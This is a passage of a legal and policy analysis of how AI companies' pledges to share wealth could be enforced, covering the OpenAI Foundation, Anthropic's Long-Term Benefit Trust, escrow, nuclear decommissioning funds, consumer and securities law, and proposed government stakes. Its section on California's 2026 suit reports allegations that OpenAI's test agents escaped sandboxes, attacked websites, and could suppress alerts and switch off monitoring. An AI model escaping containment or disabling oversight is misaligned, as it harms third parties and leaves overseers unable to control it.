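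In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The approved grants are about 0.4% of a $275 billion stake. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion that OpenAI announced at the restructuring would take 25 years to spend.

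No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away faster. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be nearly $14 billion here. They also usually can't own more than 20% of a business's voting stock, counting insiders' holdings. Neither rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as one and raises concerns about some of the current rules for both kinds of organisation.

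Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace surprising because OpenAI's leaders think AGI is near. The Foundation could answer that if it kept $1 billion of shares and the price rose tenfold, they would be worth $10 billion in 2040. But the price might collapse, and someone who loses a job to AI in 2028 can't wait until 2040 for help. A charity with nearly all its wealth in one loss-making company has good reason to sell some of its shares early.

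The Foundation's directors decide how much to spend and on what. Most of them also serve on the company's board, so charitable money might pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. It has also asked whether any shares OpenAI gives the federal government would come from the Foundation's stake, which would spare the company's other investors dilution.

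## Trusts and escrow: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and money set aside

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company whose shares it owns, so the people who made the promise still control the shares that back it. A trust can give that control to someone else. If a company puts shares in trust for a university, the trustee becomes their legal owner and votes them, but it has to use the dividends for the university. If the trustee becomes insolvent, its own creditors can't take the shares.

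Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to control the company, not to hold money for anyone. It elects most of the directors, but it has no right to any of Anthropic's profits and no duty to share them.

### Trusts without beneficiaries

A private trust normally needs a beneficiary, because somebody has to be able to ask a court to enforce it. English judges set this rule in 1804. They made an exception for charities, which the state supervises, and allowed a few others, such as trusts to look after a grave or a horse. If the trustee of a horse's trust misspends the money, there is no beneficiary who can sue.

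Delaware and many other states now allow purpose trusts, which serve an aim instead of named people. The trust document can appoint someone to enforce the aim, and a court can do so if the document doesn't. The horse's owner might choose a vet, who could demand to see the accounts and sue over the holiday. How well this protects the aim depends on who is appointed.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose matches the company's. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The company and its stockholders are poor choices to enforce a pledge to share profits with the public, because they would be giving up the money. An attorney general might not be able to enforce the trust, since a trust that helps run a for-profit company probably isn't a charity.

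### Three directors, or four

The trust holds one Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, says that this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no economic rights and no vote on most other matters. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

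The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but it can choose only three of them on its own. It nominates the fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are likely to control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

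If the trustees and founders disagreed, each side could count on three directors and the seventh seat might stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis written shortly before the listing, reports that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, and that the chief executive could break tied votes. If the chief executive kept that power after the listing, an empty seat would favour the founders.

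The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Electing their own successors prevents investors from packing the Trust, but it also leaves the public unable to replace a trustee who turns out to be timid.

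The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They have to act through the directors they elect. If they wanted Anthropic to give away a tenth of its profits, they would need four directors to agree, but they could be sure of choosing only three.

### Who can dissolve the trust

In 2023 there were three ways to change the trust, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree a change with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the required supermajority was to rise over time because the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful.

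By the time of the listing, dissolving the trust had come to require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to an NPR report republished in Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block dissolution, which gives the trust good protection against outside investors but much weaker protection against the founders themselves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether a model was safe enough to release, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee".

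The employees matter because they receive another special class of stock. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters, and employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He too concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. The staff who have pledged the most would have the most say, which is somewhat reassuring, but they wouldn't necessarily side with the trustees.

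The founders' power can lapse. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the company holding the Class F share includes fewer than three of the founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The trust would then have the most power over the board, but this could be decades away, and a windfall might come first.

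### What shareholders of a public benefit corporation can enforce

Anthropic's directors would have public duties even without the trust. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't give any of these a fixed weight, so a board could meet this duty by giving away 20% of its profits, or by giving away nothing and spending the money on safety research.

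A version of the business judgment rule protects informed, disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director interested. A founder with more than $20 billion of Anthropic stock can therefore vote against a large donation and still be protected.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and Anthropic's listing reduced the stake they need from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares. At the offer price of $83, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so ordinary investors can now sue together. For example, 500 people with 49 shares each (about $4,070 per person) could bring a case.

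Those 500 people could argue that the board had ignored the public, but they couldn't demand a share of the profits for the public or for themselves. They could probably win only a court order for the directors to reconsider. Delaware law makes it hard to win damages from directors over the balance alone, unless the company's charter says otherwise. The trust itself probably couldn't sue under this rule, because its one share has no economic value and so falls short of the $2 million minimum.

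Under the statute's express terms, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. For Anthropic, that excludes nearly everyone. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because people want conflicting things from AI and directors would face claims whatever they did, but it leaves the intended beneficiaries dependent on investors.

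Public benefit corporations must at least tell their stockholders how they are doing on their public benefit, normally every two years. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually, includes a chapter titled "AI's benefits are shared by everyone" and a closing commentary from the trust. Reporting could embarrass a company that did little, but it doesn't create a debt.

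Anthropic's filing gives generous directors some extra protection from shareholders. Anthropic warns in it that the company may delay or abandon opportunities because of its purpose, at some cost to near-term shareholder value, so investors can't easily claim they were surprised. Few large companies have tested how far that protection goes. Ortutay names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems among the few listed public benefit corporations, and all are much smaller than Anthropic.

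### Which Anthropic shares have actually changed hands

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The new public benefit fund accounts for 5%. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the founders own about 10% of the company, so their pledge to give away 80% adds about 8%. That leaves around 7% for employees' donations and Anthropic's matching gifts. The legal force of these contributions varies widely.

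| Pledge | Legal form in late 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that two charities already own | Completed transfer | The charities, as owners |
| Anthropic's match for employees' donations | Contract | Employees who donated, and perhaps the charities |
| 5% for the Public Benefit Fund | Commitment to an entity that Anthropic owns | Shareholders at most |
| Further 2% steps for the fund | Intention | Probably nobody |
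| Founders' 80% | Intention, unless they have signed something binding | Probably nobody |

The charities' shares are the safest. Two charitable shareholders gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an irrevocable right to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, which cites agreements in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. The charities keep the shares' economic value but can't use the votes to press for larger donations.

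The exhibits also include a donation-matching contract. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. If an employee gives a charity 1,000 shares on Anthropic's promise to match them one for one, and Anthropic refuses, she has a strong claim because she gave up $83,000 of stock in reliance on that promise. The charity's claim depends on whether the contract gives it rights of its own. An employee who has pledged shares but not yet delivered them may still be able to change her mind, depending on what she signed.

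Anthropic will still indirectly own the shares in the Public Benefit Fund until the fund gives them away, which makes the fund less secure than it sounds. The first 5% would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price, counting all the shares Anthropic may have to issue. An outside trust holding those shares could sue if Anthropic tried to take them back, but the fund is a subsidiary and is unlikely to sue its parent.

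The formula for the further 2% steps is also unclear. Anthropic didn't disclose the baseline when it announced the plan, and "every 50% increase" has two possible meanings. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reaches $10 trillion. If each step is an increase of half the baseline, or $500 billion, there are 18 steps and the fund could get another 36% of the shares. If each step is 50% above the previous one, there are five steps and the fund could get another 10%.

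The founders' pledge is the largest and the least secure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding, including some stock options, which total about 1.7 billion shares. At $83 a share, 80% of that total would be worth $113 billion. But the founders named no charity that could sue, and press reports differ on whether they promised 80% of their wealth or 80% of their equity. Under either version, a founder could wait until 2060 without clearly breaking the promise.

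The founders could fix this by transferring the shares to irrevocable charitable trusts. The listing agreement restricts sales by founders for up to 365 days, but agreements like this usually allow gifts if the recipient accepts the same restriction. The founders don't need to wait in order to keep control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes however few ordinary shares they own. They may want to wait for tax reasons, or to have time to choose good charities. A trust could allow time for that choice by fixing the amount now and letting independent trustees choose the charities later.

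### How escrow works

A company may be willing to give money away only if it becomes extremely profitable. It can put the money in escrow, which means a neutral third party holds it until a stated event happens. House buyers routinely use escrow, and companies often use it when they buy other companies.

Suppose an AI company deposits $1 billion with a bank for a windfall fund. Under the agreement, the bank pays the deposit to the fund when the company's yearly profit first exceeds 0.1% of gross world product, or about $111 billion at the world economy's 2024 size. If that hasn't happened by 2060, the company gets its money back. Until one of these happens, neither the company nor the fund can withdraw the deposit alone.

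The bank has to be able to check the trigger without using much judgment. A certificate from an independent accountant comparing two published figures would work well, but "when the company has become extraordinarily wealthy" would be too vague. If the two sides disagreed over the trigger, the bank would probably hand the money to a court and let them argue there.

The release terms matter just as much. If the bank needs both sides' signatures, the company can delay payment by refusing to sign. It would be better to let the fund present the accountant's certificate and give the company 30 days to object in court. If the company doesn't object, the bank pays. The company would then have to sue to get the money back, whereas under an ordinary contract the fund would have to sue to be paid.

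A proper escrow also keeps the deposit away from the company's creditors. If the company went bankrupt, they could generally claim only its right to a refund if the trigger never happened. But in America, a bankruptcy court can usually undo a gift that an insolvent company made in the previous two years. Creditors could probably also reach the money if the company had kept the right to withdraw it at any time.

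This protection from creditors is of limited use for a windfall pledge, because a bankrupt company is unlikely to meet the profit trigger and the deposit would eventually go to its creditors anyway. If the company deposits its own shares, creditors can't seize them, but the shares will be worth little or nothing if the company fails. Escrow therefore mainly protects against a successful company going back on its pledge.

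### Saving to close a nuclear power station

Nuclear power stations offer the best-developed example of setting money aside for a distant public obligation. Dismantling a reactor and disposing of its radioactive parts costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the money is needed after the plant has stopped earning any. An owner could promise to pay and then go bankrupt, leaving taxpayers to pay for the cleanup.

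America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to show, while a reactor is still running, that they will have the money to decommission it. Most use a trust fund outside their control. The commission sets a minimum amount based on the reactor's type and size, and adjusts it for the cost of labour, energy and waste disposal. Owners must report on their funds at least every two years, and every year as closure approaches.

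Suppose dismantling will cost $1 billion in 40 years, in today's money, and the fund earns 2% a year after inflation. The owner has to pay in about $16.6 million a year, a modest operating cost for a plant that sells electricity every day. The payments total $662 million, and investment returns supply the other $338 million.

The money is also released in stages. The owner can spend 3% of the minimum amount on planning, and another 20% after it has closed the reactor and given the commission its plan. It can't spend the rest until it submits a detailed cost estimate for the site. A windfall fund could copy this by releasing a small amount first to hire staff and larger amounts after it had published accounts.

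These funds have survived the failure of their owners. When the Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019, the billions of dollars in its decommissioning trusts remained reserved for its reactors. But a trust can't prevent investment losses. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. People also disagree about what the money can be spent on. Vermont objected when the commission let the owner of the closed Vermont Yankee plant use its fund to manage spent fuel.

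The system works because a regulator with power over the plant's licence can insist on it. No regulator requires AI companies to save for a windfall, so a company would have to set up the fund voluntarily and agree to outside inspection.

### Securing a windfall that doesn't exist yet

Every reactor closes eventually, and engineers can estimate the cost, but a windfall may never happen. If it does, the payment could be larger than anything the company earned beforehand. In the earlier example for 2026, payments of $488.12 billion a year would start in ten years. To save for just the first payment at 2% interest, the company would have to set aside about $44.6 billion every year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

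Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that September, but it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It couldn't responsibly lock up much of that cash for a payment it might never owe. The company therefore can't set aside the windfall itself in advance, but it can hand over shares, grant rights to future shares, or make a small deposit.

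A $1 billion deposit would be less than 1% of Anthropic's cash and about 0.2% of one year's payment in the example. Its best use would be to pay for enforcement. If it earned 4% a year, it would provide $40 million annually for accountants and lawyers without further payments from the company, which would narrow the gap in resources between a small charity and an enormously rich defendant.

Shares can secure far more. If Anthropic put its 5% into an irrevocable outside trust and the company's value then rose tenfold, the stake would grow from $75 billion to $750 billion, before any dilution. Nobody at Anthropic would have to approve another transfer. The trust might still wait a long time for income, since Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so the trust should have the right to sell some of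 the shares.

Rights to future shares, such as the convertible bond described earlier, would cost existing investors less. The company should set aside enough authorised shares when it grants the rights, so that a later board can't say it has none available. It should also instruct the firm that keeps its share register to issue the shares when it receives an accountant's certificate. Otherwise the trust would have to sue the company to get the shares it is owed.

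A trust separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust should hold the shares, with different trustees and no say in the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust seems convenient because it already exists and has eminent trustees, but it would be a bad choice. Anthropic designed it to have trustees with no financial interest in the company, and a 5% stake would give them the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation.

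## Suing over public statements: California's 2026 case against OpenAI

A state can sue a company for misleading the public even if the company never signed a contract. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that the company broke a promise. California brought such a case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It concerns assurances about safety, not the sharing of wealth, and as of December 2026 California has not proved any of its allegations in court. But AI companies often publish benefit pledges on the same websites as their safety assurances, so the law behind California's case could cover some of those pledges too.

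### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed defendants, whom he can identify later, without relying on his separate powers over charities. His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To show that OpenAI's statements were "fraudulent" under this law, Bonta has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone acted on them.

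According to the California Department of Justice's complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, using secure sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments meant to stop models from escaping and doing damage. The state alleges that in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account may help OpenAI show that it did not intend the attack, but it makes its claim of constant oversight harder to defend.

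Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. This matters for benefit pledges because a state can sue a company whose published policy misleads readers about how it operates, even though the policy isn't a contract with them.

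Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. He argues that its potential harm to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's assurances, so Bonta could win it even if they were all accurate. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already combined deception and nuisance claims in a suit over ChatGPT's effects on users, and it also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

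OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. 韓 reports in *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全* that Pusateri also described most of the incidents as low-level, with limited impact. His point about other laboratories is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. It may help more against the nuisance claim, because a judge has to weigh the risks of testing against its value.

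The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But OpenAI had adopted a policy in September of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other companies may conclude from this that disclosing less is safer.

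### Facts, intentions, forecasts and praise

OpenAI's assurances described what it was doing at the time, so Bonta can compare them with the company's records. Someone suing over a benefit pledge would usually lack this advantage, because a pledge mostly describes what a company will do later, and breaking it doesn't by itself make it a lie.

But a promise implies that the company intends to keep it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business, when they wanted it to pay off debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. One judge remarked that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". California law also treats making a promise with no intention of performing it as a form of deceit.

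| What a company might tell the public | Type of statement | When it would be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| We have put 5% of our shares in a trust for the public | Present fact | If the trust doesn't have the shares |
| We will put 5% of our shares in a trust next year | Intention | If the board has already decided not to |
| AI will double everyone's income by 2040 | Forecast | If the company doesn't believe it or knows it has no basis |
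| We are committed to benefiting humanity | Vague praise | Almost never |

A company sued over a public statement can argue that it was "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable person would treat it as a factual claim, because nobody could check it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove that commitment. Unfortunately, this defence gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague. A company's lawyers might well advise it to replace "5% of our shares" with "a meaningful share".

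Suppose a company has pledged 5% of its shares to the public, and its board privately decides in March 2027 never to hand them over. If its website keeps advertising the pledge until 2029, it is misleading from March 2027, and California would have four years to sue. If the board instead makes that decision in 2029 and takes the page down the same day, there is probably no deception, even though the public ends up with nothing in both cases.

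Proving the earlier decision would require board minutes or private messages, like the notes by OpenAI's president that Musk's lawyers obtained. An attorney general can demand such records before suing, which most private plaintiffs can't do.

### Nike's factories and corporate free speech

A company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its pledge as part of a public debate about AI. California's leading case on this defence is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, saying among other things that its workers received free meals and health care and were paid, on average, double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998, alleging that such claims were false.

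The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought Nike was taking part in a political debate. In 2002, California's highest court disagreed by four votes to three. It classified Nike's statements as commercial speech because the company had made factual claims about its own operations, to an audience that included likely customers, to sell its products. The First Amendment doesn't protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. The dissenting judges worried that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked a lawsuit over every mistake.

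The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the main question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

On this test, Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares has a good chance of counting as commercial speech, because it concerns the company's own conduct and some customers might choose Claude because of it. Altman and Pachocki's hope that everyone will have "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" reads more like an opinion about how society should work. *Kasky* therefore removes one defence for companies that make specific claims about their good deeds, but it has little effect on general statements about shared prosperity.

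### Customers can sue, but beneficiaries usually can't

Kasky sued on behalf of the public and didn't claim any loss of his own. The 2004 rule on lost money or property would bar his suit today.

Customers can sometimes meet this requirement. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. California's highest court held that buyers who would not have bought the locks without that label had lost money, even if the locks worked.

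Suppose an AI company advertises that it gives 5% of its subscription income to malaria clinics but gives nothing. A subscriber who chose the company for that reason and paid $20 a month for a year could ask for some or all of that $240 back. A family that a clinic would have treated has paid the company nothing, so it has no claim under this law. The missing donations would be $12 per subscriber, or $120 million for 10 million subscribers. If subscribers sued as a class and many didn't collect their $12, a judge might send the unclaimed money to a related charity, possibly the clinics, but the clinics couldn't count on it.

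A rival or a former donor may also use these laws. Musk (2024) alleged unfair competition and false advertising in his complaint against OpenAI, but the claims that reached the jury in 2026 concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

### Federal consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" nationwide. The FTC, which enforces it, asks whether a statement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false claim about where subscription money goes could be deceptive under this test. A promise of prosperity for everyone, including people who don't use the product, is less likely to affect what anyone buys.

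Private groups can't sue under Section 5, so when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, objected to OpenAI's practices, it had to turn to the FTC. It requested an investigation, an injunction and the deletion or surrender of improperly obtained data and models (EPIC, 2024). In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC can't recover money for consumers through its most direct route to court, which leaves it with slower procedures.

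The FTC can still turn a company's public statements into a lasting legal duty through a settlement. In 2012, Facebook settled allegations that it had misled users about privacy by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. A similar settlement over a benefit pledge could require a company to donate a set amount by a set date or face penalties. But the FTC would first need a good deception case, and the company would have to agree to the terms.

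### Investors can sue for their own losses

Anthropic's stock-market listing added public investors to the groups who could sue over misleading statements. Those who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

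Puffery is a defence in these suits too. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled against Hewlett-Packard investors who had sued after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, largely because such codes express aspirations. A judge would probably treat Anthropic's hope to "bring forth an age of miracles", which The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* quotes from its filing, the same way. A false statement that the public fund already had its shares would be much riskier for the company.

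But investors recover only their own losses, and they might gain from a broken pledge. If Anthropic cancelled its 5% gift, the other shareholders would own the whole company instead of 95%. A share valued at $83 with the gift expected would then be worth about $87.40. Investors would lose money only if the broken pledge did enough damage to outweigh that gain, perhaps because researchers resigned and customers left.

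If the price fell to $75, someone with 100 shares who had paid $83 for each might recover $800. The people who were supposed to benefit from the gift would get none of that money. If a public fund already owned some of the shares, it would indirectly pay part of the investors' compensation.

### Where the money would go

Bonta has asked for an injunction, the return of money or property taken unfairly, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, two defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting one violation for each person who saw a misleading assurance could produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302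 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

The state and county would share the penalties, and none of the money would have to go to the people named in a benefit pledge. A court can also order a company to return money to customers, but someone who was only promised a gift paid nothing that could be returned. Since 2024, the attorney general has been able to make a company give up other profits from deceptive practices, with the money going to a state fund for fraud victims. OpenAI may have few such profits, since it is still losing a lot of money.

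Under the nuisance claim, a court could order OpenAI to pay for repairs. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay for removing it from older homes. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. A judge might order an AI company to help secure computer systems that its agents had put at risk. But this remedy is for removing a hazard, and keeping the profits from AI isn't a public nuisance, so a nuisance claim couldn't make a company share them.

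An injunction would help users if it made OpenAI's testing safer or its assurances more accurate. If a benefit pledge were misleading, though, the company could usually comply by correcting or withdrawing the statement. A judge who finds that a company never intended to give away 5% of its shares can stop it from claiming otherwise, but would have little basis under these laws for making it give the shares away.

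The promised beneficiaries have a better chance of getting something from a settlement than from a trial, because a company can agree to things that a judge could not order. Nike's $1.5 million went to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factory conditions, and some of it paid for programmes for workers. The sum was small for Nike, but workers probably got more from it than they would have if Kasky had won at trial.

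## Contracts with governments: public shareholdings and the tobacco settlement

In 1998, America's largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits from 46 states by promising to pay them billions of dollars a year, with no end date. The companies are still paying 28 years later, so the contract is good evidence of how a pledge to governments works over time. The AI proposals of 2026 would mostly give shares to the public, and none had become binding by December.

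### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. The fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The paper doesn't set a size for the fund or commit OpenAI to contribute anything. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so nobody could sue to enforce them.

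That summer, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the federal government, after more than a year of talks between Sam Altman and White House officials. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks, and nobody had agreed on final terms.

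At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $9.

President Trump liked the idea. In June he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it, Mint reported. His remarks are not legally binding. As of early December, neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement.

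If OpenAI did promise the shares and the government gave nothing in return, the government would have only a promised gift until OpenAI issued them, like the university in the earlier example. But an AI company most wants contracts, export licences and light regulation from a government, and exchanging those for shares would look like selling favours.

Fortune reports that the administration would probably also need authorisation from Congress to hold the equity. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that a formal national fund "cannot be created by executive order". Even if a president could accept the shares without Congress, citizens could not receive their $9 until Congress voted to appropriate the money, because the Constitution requires an appropriation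 before money leaves the Treasury.

### A 50% tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer compulsory. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres, chips and advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of its shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, halving every existing shareholder's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 22% to 11%.

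The drafting avoids several weaknesses of voluntary pledges. A company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to issue the same number to the fund, so dilution could not shrink the public's half. This duty would override any limit in the company's charter. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, and shareholders could not sue those directors for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

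*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This would require $350 billion in cash annually. According to the bill, the fund need not sell shares to make the payments. But if it relied on dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because other shareholders would receive half. Profitable chipmakers could supply part of that, but OpenAI is losing money and Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend. The fund would therefore probably have to sell shares, and each sale would reduce its votes.

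The Treasury could enforce the tax. Leddy reports that a company failing to hand over its shares would face a penalty of only $1 million, but it would still owe the shares. Citizens would be in a much weaker position, because the bill leaves their payments to future decisions by Congress. Someone who received $1,000 one year couldn't sue if Congress voted for $200 the next.

The companies would certainly challenge such a law. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* that the bill could face constitutional claims, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Opponents would probably argue that the supposed tax was a seizure of property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. But Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control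 of Congress, and it lapses on 3 January 2027, when that Congress ends.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

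| Arrangement | Source of the duty | Who could enforce it | Must Congress act? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund paper | None | Nobody | Yes, to create the fund | Under discussion |
| OpenAI's reported transfer of 1–5% | Gift, or contract if the government gives something in return | The government, once it has the shares or a contract | Probably to hold the shares, and yes to pay citizens | No agreement announced |
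| Trump's partnership idea | None so far | Nobody | Same as for the transfer | Remarks and talks |
| Sanders's 50% tax | Statute | The Treasury | Yes | Not passed |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Nobody | No | Signed |
| Government's stake in Intel | Contract | Intel and the government | Disputed | In force |

### What the Intel agreement contains

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to sell the US government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. Most of this was money Intel already expected. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks the $8.9 billion down into $5.7 billion of unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips.

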